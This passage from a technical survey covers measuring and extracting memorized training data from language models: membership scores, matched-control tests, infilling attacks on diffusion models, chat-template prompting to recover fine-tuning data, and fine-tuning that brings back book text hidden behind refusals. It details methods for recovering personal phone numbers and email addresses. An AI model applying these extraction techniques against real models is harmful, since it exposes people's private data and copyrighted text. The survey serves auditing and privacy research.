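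The researchers removed any sentence in the first two groups that occurred in the training data. Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than real prefixes did, but the chance of a copy grows with repeated runs. When the researchers ran each everyday sentence ten times, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long copy.

The highest figure, 41.4%, is for OLMo 3 with no prompt. It mostly copied programming exercises and code, while the other models mainly reproduced licences, templates and formulaic newspaper notices. But repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the data, Comma still copied slightly more without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with a real prefix (5.1%).

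Even with a real prefix, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs contained the document's true next 50 tokens. Most of the long copies came from other documents, so a test for only the expected suffix misses them. That test suits a rights-holder who wants to know about one work, but a developer who wants to know how much training text its users will see needs to search the whole dataset.

All three were base models. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the rates to chatbots, because later training could make copying more or less common. Their prompts also weren't sampled from real use, and people seldom run a model without a prompt.

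### Checking extracted text with membership scores

The model may generate twenty different continuations, of which at most one is correct, and an adversary who doesn't know the real suffix has to guess which. Since the GPT-2 study, researchers have used membership scores to pick the continuations most likely to be correct. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tests how much the newer scores help.

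The researchers took 1,000 passages that occur only once in the Pile. These came from a benchmark whose makers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. GPT-Neo 1.3B generated 20 candidate suffixes for each passage's prefix, and the researchers ranked them by each score. Choosing the candidate with the highest probability gave the correct suffix for 50.8% of prefixes. The best of the other scores, Min-K%, reached 51.0%. Min-K%++ did worse than plain probability, at 47.3%.

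Nearly half of the top candidates were therefore wrong, and the next step was to decide which ones to believe. Here the scores differed more:

| Score | AUC | Correct suffixes accepted, at 5% of wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 0.826 | 37.2% |
| Min-K% | 0.839 | 38.3% |
| Min-K%++ | 0.557 | 6.5% |
| S-ReCaLL | 0.879 | 40.9% |

S-ReCaLL, which the researchers proposed, compares how well the model predicts the suffix with and without the prefix. A memorized suffix should be much easier to predict with the prefix. In practice, S-ReCaLL is only slightly better than filtering by probability alone. At these rates, about 88% of the suffixes accepted using probability alone would be correct, compared with 89% using S-ReCaLL. Either filter is useful if the adversary can accept losing about 60% of the correct suffixes.

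Plain probability does much better here than it did at detecting pre-training data, but the task is easier. Every prefix came from the training data, and the wrong candidates were the model's own guesses at passages it had not fully memorized. The scores separate correct completions from wrong ones, but this doesn't show that anyone could use them to tell whether an arbitrary document was in the training data.

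The filter also works on fine-tuned models, where the consequences can be more serious. Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two small models on emails, including 2,000 with phone numbers they would try to recover. Given the text before a number that had occurred once, greedy decoding recovered the number 33.5% of the time from Llama-3.2-1B and 44.8% from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. For numbers that had occurred five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Plain probability separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 on both models, so an adversary could often identify the correct numbers without calling them.

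### Filling gaps in diffusion language models

Everything so far assumes a model that writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Its extraction probability is still a product of token probabilities, but each one depends on which other tokens the model has already filled in. Since that order can change from run to run, one pass through the model is no longer enough to compute the extraction probability.

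Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, estimate the probability that a diffusion model reproduces a text by averaging over many random mask patterns. For 200 training passages, averages over 1,024 patterns closely matched the success rates observed in 100,000 generations per passage. This takes more computation than a single forward pass but much less than sampling.

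The number of steps matters because a diffusion model chooses the tokens it fills in at one step independently of each other. Suppose two blanks could hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that fills both at once has a 25% chance of writing "New York", and might write "New Angeles". If it fills one blank first, it can use that word to choose the other, and the chance rises to 50%. Luo and colleagues proved that when the order is fixed, splitting steps into smaller ones never lowers the probability of exact recovery, assuming that more correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover.

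They then tested 3,000 email addresses from a fine-tuning dataset, prompting with the text before each one. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, had at least a 50% chance of producing a given address within 10,000 attempts for 9 of the addresses when it filled all the blanks at once, and for 179 when it filled the blanks one at a time. They also trained a left-to-right model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. By the same measure, the left-to-right model leaked 213 addresses and the diffusion model leaked 16.

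However, for a model that can use text on both sides of a gap, text from both sides is a better prompt than a prefix. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B and showed it 50 tokens of each 100-token passage. The model reproduced the rest exactly in 0.18% of cases when it saw the first 50 tokens, and in 0.41% when it saw 25 from each end.

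The gap was much wider for personal details. Wang and Asokan considered an adversary who has a redacted copy of the training documents, perhaps from a court disclosure, and uses the model to fill in the redactions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 emails, LLaDA-8B recovered 40.5% of the email addresses this way, compared with 16.3% when given only the preceding text. Before fine-tuning it recovered only 1.4%, so the surrounding text alone does not explain the higher rate.

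Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model with the same fine-tuning, recovered 35.9% of the email addresses from the preceding text. It recovered about 50% when the researchers sampled 16 candidates for each address and chose the one that best fitted the text on both sides. Llama still leaked more addresses, but by a much smaller margin than in a test with prefixes alone. Both models had been fine-tuned with five passes through a small dataset. Nobody has measured how much LLaDA reveals about its original training data, which its developers have not published.

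## Telling memorization from predictable text

A model can have a high probability of producing a training text without having memorized it. The simplest case is when the prompt already contains the text. For *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50-token Wikipedia passages word for word. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from newer articles it had never seen. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for a large leak of training data.

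Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in their GPT-2 study and dealt with it by using only short prompts. But a short prompt can still mislead. In 2024 Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorized if a search finds a prompt, usually gibberish, that has fewer tokens than the text and makes the model output it. Using a version of this method on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended.

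The Brunson result is only one example, and both the success criterion and the prompt made it easier to obtain. The published code often reported success for prompts that didn't work, so Cooper and colleagues accepted any prompt that gave the target's tokens an average probability of at least 0.9. At that threshold, the chance of producing the whole 23-token remark can be as low as 9%. The prompt also included several of Brunson's words, such as "worst", "possible" and "scenario", while the Gretzky prompt shared no words with its target. But the original method allows both kinds of prompt, so success with it doesn't establish that a model has memorized a quotation.

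### Setting a threshold from matched controls

Cooper and colleagues propose running every extraction procedure on matched controls as well:

1. Before seeing any scores, fix the prompts, the sampling rule, the score and the acceptable false-positive rate.
2. Collect the controls in the same way as the candidates (the texts to be tested).
3. Score the controls and the candidate identically, usually by extraction probability.
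4. Claim memorization only if few enough controls score as high as the candidate.

The last step uses a conformal p-value. With $N$ controls, it is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}.$$

Suppose there are 99 controls. If none of them reaches the candidate's score, the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. If four do, it is 5/100, or 0.05. An auditor who had decided to accept a 5% false-positive rate would claim memorization in both cases, and one who had decided on 1% would do so only in the first. The candidate has to score strictly higher than the fifth-highest control at the 5% rate, and strictly higher than every control at the 1% rate.

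This works because a non-member picked in the same way as the 99 controls is just one of 100 similar texts. It is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. This reasoning holds however the scores are distributed, whereas LiRA assumes a normal distribution. However, the number of controls limits how low the p-value can go. With 99 controls it can't fall below 0.01, and a claim at a 0.1% false-positive rate needs at least 999.

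The "repeat after me" prompt doesn't cause false positives under this test. It raises the controls' scores as much as the candidates', so the threshold rises too and the auditor makes no claim. The same applies to any other method that makes seen and unseen text equally easy to produce.

### What the guarantee needs and leaves out

The stated false-positive rate is accurate only if the controls are well chosen. If some of them were in the training data, their high scores raise the threshold and the auditor misses memorized texts. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for reasons other than memorization, such as unfamiliar names, the threshold is too low and the auditor makes too many false claims. An accused developer should therefore check first whether the controls were harder to predict for such reasons.

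The guarantee applies to one candidate at a time. An auditor who tests 5,000 non-members at a 0.1% false-positive rate should expect about five false claims. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the acceptable error among the tests, but it requires many controls. With 5,000 controls, an auditor can keep the chance of making even one false claim below 5% for at most 250 candidates. Keeping it below 0.1% for 5,000 candidates would take about five million controls. The less demanding Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of claims that are false.

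The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. If the threshold is the highest of 99 controls, the intended false-positive rate is 1%, but there is about a 5% chance that the actual rate is above 3%. More controls narrow the range. With 5,000 controls and a 0.1% target, the actual rate will be between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets.

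The test does not limit false negatives, so a score below the threshold is not evidence that a text was absent from the training data.

The test also does not fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection that the false-positive rate for other texts may not apply to the disputed one. For example, reviews of a famous novel could more easily explain a score slightly above the best control's score than one a billion times above it.

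### Short matches and long matches

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages in its training data from Wikipedia articles dated 2021 to 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prompt was the 50 tokens before the suffix.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor set by the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
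| Extraction probability that a candidate must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members that exceed it, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 377 members and 91 controls. Adding one to both the control count and the total, as in the p-value, gives the floor of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. This is about a quarter of the members' rate, so a study without controls would have wrongly counted all 377 matches as evidence of memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 37 members and one control, which contained text from before the training cutoff.

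The last two rows use extraction probabilities instead of greedy decoding. Unseen 10-token suffixes are often so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 95% to suggest memorization. An unseen 50-token suffix almost never has a one-in-100,000 chance of being generated, so a much lower probability is strong evidence of memorization. The 50-token test therefore detects more memorization, even though the model reproduces far fewer of the longer suffixes outright.

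A few bad controls can make the measured memorization rate much too low. Cooper and colleagues checked the controls for the 50-token test and found 12 that contained older text. Removing them raised the memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed, about 0.02%. The table includes these 12, so its figure of 2.64% is probably a little low.

A difference in dates could bias the results the other way, as in the WikiMIA benchmark. If the newer articles are harder to predict, predictability accounts for more than a quarter of the 10-token matches. A blind classifier would help show how different the two groups are.

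### A census of one book

A rights-holder usually wants to know how much of one particular book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues measured this by scoring every passage in the book instead of a sample. They compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, using the same overlapping 100-token windows as the earlier book study.

After removing quotations of older text, they set each threshold at the highest score of any window in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly trained on. A single well-known line could have pushed the threshold close to 1. They used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked every passage before removal.

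These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
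| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | Almost none | Almost none |

For a 50-token suffix, even a threshold as small as $10^{-21}$ means an average probability of about 0.38 per token, which is high for prose that the model has never seen. The last column shows that most of the evidence isn't borderline.

*Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its windows scored above the threshold. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this negative result that Meta had not used the book.

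A census provides no p-value or false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they aren't independent samples. The threshold depends on the most predictable passage in a single control book, and another book by the same author could give a different threshold. Testing several control books would show how much the result depends on the choice of book.

### Memorized but not extractable

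Because nobody could obtain the least probable of these passages by sampling, Cooper and colleagues propose that a text should count as *extractably memorized* only if it meets two conditions:

- Its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls.
- A fixed procedure would produce it within a stated number of attempts, with a stated probability.

With the previous section's limits of 100,000 attempts and a 95% probability, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable verbatim. Allowing up to five token edits raises this to 18.7%. More than half of the book is therefore memorized but not extractable.

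The second condition applies to any procedure that uses a similar amount of computation, not just random sampling. The beam search described in the previous section recovered passages covering 10.4% of the book verbatim, using about as much computation as 20 samples per passage. These included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed. A report that calls a text "not extractable" should therefore name the procedure as well as the number of attempts.

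### The dispute over extraction as evidence

Some researchers doubt that a verbatim match, even a long one, is good evidence of what was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-2-style models they trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led a model to produce the next 25 exactly. They found 151,598 of these 50-token sequences for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, deleted every exact copy from the data, and trained a new model from scratch.

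The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences. When the researchers also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed about 31% of the data, the figure fell to about 1%.

Many of the surviving sequences came from web templates, such as genealogy pages that differ only in the surname. Those that passed the strictest filter were mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where many of the sequences were also boilerplate, such as software licences.

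Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one experiment, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce the original text, although a search of the fine-tuning data for phrases from that text would have found almost nothing. A developer's report that a text has no overlap with the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model never learned from it.

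Morris and colleagues, who measured how much models can store, object more broadly that a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string, and that a model can correctly add two numbers without having seen that sum. They trained small models on 64-token sequences of web text, with exact duplicates removed. As they added training data, the models' success at completing training sequences fell until it almost matched their success on held-out sequences. They concluded that, with enough data, generalization explained all the remaining successful extractions.

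Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as non-members. A model trained on fifty slightly different copies of a passage can memorize it, so completing the passage is evidence of memorization even if that exact version was missing from the training data.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues support this reply. They searched the training data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They mainly criticized the common practice of calling a text a member only if it shares a phrase of some fixed length with the data. Both groups accept that the models had trained on very similar text, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the exact version a member.

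The reply to Morris and colleagues is less decisive. Near-duplicates in the held-out text could explain some of its completions, but Morris and colleagues made a matched comparison between training text and held-out text, and found almost no difference in their largest datasets. Their result applies to small models and data without repetition, so it doesn't contradict the results for popular novels, which a large model may have seen many times.

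Other studies overstate how much models memorize. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models reproduce large parts of copyrighted books. That study counted matches as short as five words and prompted models with detailed plot summaries. It removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still have built new matches from the summary's names and events. It ran no controls on unseen books, so it isn't clear how much of the reported coverage reflects memorization. Cooper published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in copyright cases.

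### Texts without a good control

Sometimes no matched control exists. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, and the existing ones have probably all been on the web for years. An auditor can use recent mysteries by other authors, or recent English prose in general, but can then claim only that the model predicts the story better than it predicts those texts. Using several controls and keeping the strictest threshold gives some protection against a poorly matched control. In the census, this would mean applying the threshold of $10^{-21}$ to all four books.

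Very short texts provide almost no true non-members to use as controls, because almost every sequence of one or two tokens occurs somewhere in a large training set. Standard licences and contract clauses pose a similar problem, because even a new document is likely to repeat old wording.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) offers a possible fallback that needs no control text. For a prefix $p$ and suffix $s$, it requires a high extraction probability and also a high value of

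$$\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)},$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of the suffix after any starting text. A stock phrase such as "all rights reserved" is likely after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. But the ratio doesn't exclude everything predictable. The last days of the week, for example, are far more likely after the first ones than after most other text. The metric is therefore better at filtering out common phrases than at replacing controls.

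The ideal control is to test the same text on a model that never trained on it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues train models in pairs to allow this comparison. Both models in a pair learn from the same large English collection, but the researchers insert chosen book passages, biographies and test questions into the data for only one. Any difference in how well the two models predict an inserted passage is due to the insertions or to chance in training. Such pairs are useful for checking a method before using it elsewhere, but an auditor of a released model rarely has a matching model trained without the text in question.

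## Drawing out training text with chat templates and further training

Besides scoring texts, an auditor with the weights can start generation at a point in the chat format where a hosted service would never let a user begin, or train the model further and see what it then produces. Either method can draw out training text that ordinary prompts miss, but either can also make the model better at producing similar text that was not in its training data.

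### Starting from an empty chat template

A chat service wraps each message in the template's markers before the model receives it. With an open-weight model, the user can send only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues from there, writing a user message and usually an answer too. Since developers typically introduce these markers during fine-tuning, the model has learned to associate them with fine-tuning data.

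In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo 2 13B, whose roughly 939,000 fine-tuning examples are public. They generated up to a million samples from the model and searched for the fine-tuning example closest to each one.

How many matches they found depended on how they measured closeness. They first counted the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other and computed

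$$1-\frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

Almost none of 100,000 samples reached the usual string-matching threshold of 0.9. The researchers then used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1 for similarity, and the researchers chose a threshold of 0.95 after reading examples. They estimate that string matching had missed at least nine in ten matches, and they call this estimate conservative.

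For example, one sample was a multiple-choice question about the value of $y$ in $12^3\times 6^4\div 432=y$, with five options. A fine-tuning example has the same question and the same correct answer, 5184, as option E, but the four wrong options and some of the surrounding words are different. The string similarity is only 0.699, but the embedding similarity is 0.986. A developer who had paid for that question would probably consider it copied.

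### Memorization or a shared pattern

A high similarity score doesn't establish that the model memorized the example, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to write new questions of the same kind. In the arithmetic case, a shared error is better evidence. Both texts lose the superscripts in the worked solution, so that $12^3\times 6^4$ becomes "(12)3 x 64", and a model that had only learned to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to make the same error. Another sample repeated an ungrammatical question about discounted saris almost word for word, but its answer was wrong.

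Other matches above the threshold are less convincing. One pairs two lists of simple equations that have the same odd labels but different numbers. Another pairs a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year, with one in which she was 55 inches. The fine-tuning data contains many variants of such problems, so a model could produce another without remembering any particular one.

The search also raises scores because it keeps only the best match out of 939,000. Even a trivia question about "September Song" scored 0.75 against its nearest example, which was about a different song. When the researchers gave the model only a start-of-text marker, the average best score was 0.857. Adding the user's marker raised it to 0.892, so the template steers the model towards the fine-tuning data, but much of the similarity was there without it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026)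 similarly warns that its own embedding measure cannot by itself distinguish leaked training data from ordinary similarity in meaning.

Barbero and colleagues don't report a comparison with held-out examples, so it isn't clear how many of the extra matches reflect memorization. A developer could find out by fine-tuning a model on a random half of the examples and counting how many of the model's samples match each half. If the model had learned only the general pattern, the two counts would be about equal. Variants of the same question would have to go in the same half, or memorizing one would produce matches in both.

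Some fine-tuning examples had no close match among the million samples, while others had very close ones. Examples were more likely to reappear if similar text had occurred in earlier stages of training.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

The same approach recovered questions used for reinforcement learning. Barbero and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model built by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on public mathematics problems. The model consistently produced a question, some reasoning and an answer. Some of the questions matched training problems word for word, including one on dividing two polynomials. The model generated the reasoning itself, since the training set contains only questions and answers.

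This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers and never asks it to predict the question. The researchers suggest, as speculation, that learning an answer can make the question more probable as a side effect, because the same weights produce both. If a training step raises the log-probability of answer $A$ to question $Q$, the log-probability of the question changes by approximately

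$$\eta\,\nabla\log P(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla\log P(Q),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The change is positive whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

Many training questions did become more probable than under Qwen2.5, with some probabilities rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. But the researchers didn't measure whether the probabilities of similar questions outside the training set rose as much. Alibaba also hasn't published Qwen2.5's training data, which may already have included some of the problems, so reproducing a question verbatim doesn't show which stage of training it came from.

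### Training a new model on the samples

A competitor may care less about whether the samples are copies than about whether they are useful. To test this, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model twice, once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 extracted samples. These are four of the eight benchmark results:

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
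|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following instructions | 66.2% | 50.3% |

A model trained on the extracted samples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, but it was much worse at following instructions. The researchers also trained a Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems, extracted a new set of 57,000 from it, and trained a fresh copy on those. The copy did about as well as the first model on four mathematics benchmarks.

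Neither result is evidence of memorization, because a model can learn a great deal from another model's output even if none of it is copied from training data. Some of the benefit may have come from Gemini 2.5, which filtered and cleaned the samples. But for a company worried about trade secrets, the results show that publishing a fine-tuned model can give away much of the value of the fine-tuning data.

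### Training a model to rebuild a text

Further training can also help an auditor test whether a particular text was in the training data. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, start from the idea that a model can more easily learn to rebuild a text it has already trained on. Their method, ADRA, has four steps:

1. Split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending.
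2. Have the model write several continuations of the beginning, usually 32, and reward those that share words and phrases with the real ending.
3. Use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded continuations more likely, and repeat this for 30 to 200 steps.
4. Generate new continuations. Their overlap with the real ending is the membership score.

The danger is that the rewards will teach the model every ending, including those of non-members. ADRA limits this by comparing each continuation with eight endings, the real one and seven distractors from other candidates. If $s_{\text{real}}$ is the overlap with the real ending and $s_{\text{other}}$ is the highest overlap with a distractor, the reward is

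$$r=\max(s_{\text{real}},s_{\text{other}}).$$

The model's output gets as much reward for resembling a distractor as for resembling the real ending, so the training should favour the real ending mainly when the model is already more likely to produce it.

A second version, ADRA+, also uses a loss-based score such as Min-K% to estimate the probability $p$ that the text is a member. Its reward is

$$r=p\max(s_{\text{real}},s_{\text{other}})+(1-p)s_{\text{other}}.$$

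If a continuation has an overlap of 0.6 with the real ending and 0.4 with the closest distractor, ADRA gives it a reward of 0.6. ADRA+ gives it 0.58 if $p$ is 0.9, but only 0.44 if $p$ is 0.2, so it rewards the model less for rebuilding texts that already look like non-members.

Detection improved as reinforcement learning continued on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, but ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates made detection worse. Word overlap also worked better as a reward than embedding similarity or another model's judgement, which the model could more easily score well on without reconstructing the text.

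The table compares AUCs on the original texts. The loss column gives the best AUC from up to five loss-based scores, and the sampling column gives the AUC for the overlap of continuations from the unmodified model.

| Stage and texts | Loss | Sampling | ADRA | ADRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: BookMIA | 0.633 | 0.736 | 0.762 | 0.784 |
| Pre-training: Wikipedia, paired versions | 0.506 | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
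| Pre-training: arXiv papers | 0.711 | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| Fine-tuning: olympiad problems | 0.703 | 0.595 | 0.671 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuning: AIME problems | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Fine-tuning: Tulu 3, multilingual instructions | 0.680 | 0.613 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuning: Tulu 3, ChatGPT conversations | 0.662 | 0.569 | 0.652 | 0.656 |
| Distillation: DeepSeek-R1 | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.984 | – |
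| Distillation: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.817 | 0.808 | 0.852 | – |

The highest figures come from comparisons where members and non-members differ in more than membership. The arXiv members date from before April 2023 and the non-members from after 2025. On BookMIA, Das and colleagues' blind classifier reached 0.91 without using the language model. The AIME members are from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, and each run tested only 16 members and 16 non-members.

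In the distillation tests, a student model learned from one teacher's solutions, and the non-members were another teacher's solutions to the same problems. A student that had picked up DeepSeek-R1's general style would favour its solutions, including ones missing from the training data. These tests therefore show which teacher the student learned from more clearly than which texts. (The paper's main text gives slightly different AUCs for them, 0.970 and 0.869.)

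The fairest comparison is on the olympiad problems, which the researchers divided at random. ADRA+ did as well there as subtracting the base model's loss, and slightly worse on the two Tulu 3 sets. When the model had instead trained on paraphrases of the olympiad problems, ADRA reached 0.694 and ADRA+ 0.685, compared with 0.601 for the subtraction. ADRA may therefore be most useful for finding benchmark questions that a developer has reworded. On the Wikipedia pairs, which were built to reduce differences in date, ADRA gave some evidence of membership while the loss-based scores gave almost none, but its score of 0.606 is too low to support a claim about a single article.

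Yin and colleagues report AUCs rather than true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it isn't clear how well ADRA would work when a false accusation would do serious harm. ADRA also needs far more computation than calculating a loss, and its detection performance sometimes peaked early in training and then declined.

A high ADRA score doesn't mean that the model can reproduce the text. For one AIME problem whose answer is 154, the reconstruction imitated the style of the solution but gave the answer as 0.

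### Recall of other books after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on some books can increase its verbatim recall of others that were not in the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported this for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a test book. The longest passages from the fine-tuned models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect, which suggests that whether further training brings back memorized text depends on the new data.

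Their experiment with Llama 3.1 405B is the most relevant to open weights because Meta published both the base model and the chat version. They measured the share of each book covered by matches of at least five words. This share was 92.0% for the base model, between 10.5% and 24.5% for the chat version, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after they fine-tuned the chat version on other books. Training the model to behave as an assistant had apparently made the text harder to elicit without removing it from the weights.

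The percentages are less certain than the direction of the change, partly because the study counted short matches and had no controls on unseen books, both of which Cooper criticized. The researchers also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, which allows many chance matches. They estimated a baseline by comparing text generated for one book with an unrelated book, and average coverage was 11.1%. This baseline is probably too low, because text about an unrelated plot should match less often than text about the right one.

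The long passages are much stronger evidence, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Passages of at least 50 words made up only 5.6% of the covered text when the training and test authors differed, but they covered 68.9% of *Coraline* in GPT-4o. Cooper also considers it well established that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorized earlier, and cites experiments that recovered news articles from ChatGPT this way.

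A developer therefore can't rely on trained refusals to keep memorized text private once the weights are public. An auditor who tests only the chat version and gets refusals learns how the model behaves as released, but little about what someone could recover by changing it. The released version is still the right one to test for what ordinary users will see.

### Giving candidates and controls the same treatment

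Text that a model produces after further training may come from the original data, from the new data, or from a general improvement at that kind of writing. Finding no exact copy in the new data doesn't rule that data out as the source, because Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues taught models whole passages using only garbled versions of them.

The matched-control test that Cooper and colleagues proposed still works here, as long as the auditor also fixes the new data and the number of training steps in advance and uses the same ones for candidates and controls. Any general improvement then raises the threshold too.

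With ADRA, this means training on candidates and controls in the same run, with the same rewards. Training only on the candidates would make them easier to rebuild whether or not they were members. Choosing the training step at which the candidates stand out most would also bias the result toward finding membership. ADRA+ may magnify any mismatch between candidates and controls, because it pushes the model harder to rebuild texts whose loss already suggests membership.

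Another check is to keep the texts the same and change the model. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the same further training to two matched models, only one of which had already been trained on the email addresses they wanted to recover. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% on the model that had seen the addresses and did not improve on the other, so the new training can't explain the gain by itself. In other tests, recovery was much weaker when the associations were random, which suggests that the model often relied on regular patterns linking people's names to their addresses.

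## Whether gradients and internal signals add to the loss

An auditor who has the weights can compute a candidate text's gradient as well as its loss, record the activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer produces), or examine how the model relates the words to one another. This extra information can't make the best possible test worse, because the auditor can still compute the loss and ignore the rest, but it is less clear whether it makes a test better.

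### When the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that under one assumption it can't. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different weights. They assumed that the probability of ending up with weights $\theta$ depends on the training data only through the summed loss:

$$P(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\propto e^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta,x_i)}.$$

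Here $\ell(\theta,x_i)$ is the loss on one training example, and the temperature $T$ measures how random training is. Under this assumption, two sets of weights with the same total loss are equally likely.

Now take a candidate text $x$ and hold the rest of the training data fixed. Let $q(\theta)$ be the probability of the weights when the developer leaves $x$ out. Adding $x$ multiplies this by $e^{-\ell(\theta,x)/T}$, and the result then has to be rescaled so that the probabilities still sum to 1:

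$$P(\theta\mid x\text{ included})=\frac{q(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,x)/T}}{\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{-\ell(\theta',x)/T}\right]}.$$

The denominator is an average over models $\theta'$ that did not train on $x$, so it doesn't depend on the released weights. Writing it as $e^{-\tau(x)/T}$ and dividing both sides by $q(\theta)$ gives the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid x\text{ included})}{P(\theta\mid x\text{ left out})}=e^{(\tau(x)-\ell(\theta,x))/T}.$$

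The best test depends on the weights only through the loss on $x$. It compares that loss with the threshold $\tau(x)$, which is roughly the loss $x$ would get from a model that had not trained on it.

Suppose $T$ is 0.1 and a text has a loss of 2.95. If its threshold is 3.1, the ratio is $e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$, which is evidence of membership. If its threshold is 2.8, the ratio is about 0.22, which is evidence against membership. The theorem therefore justifies estimating a separate threshold for each text, as LiRA does with reference models, but not flagging every text below one fixed loss.

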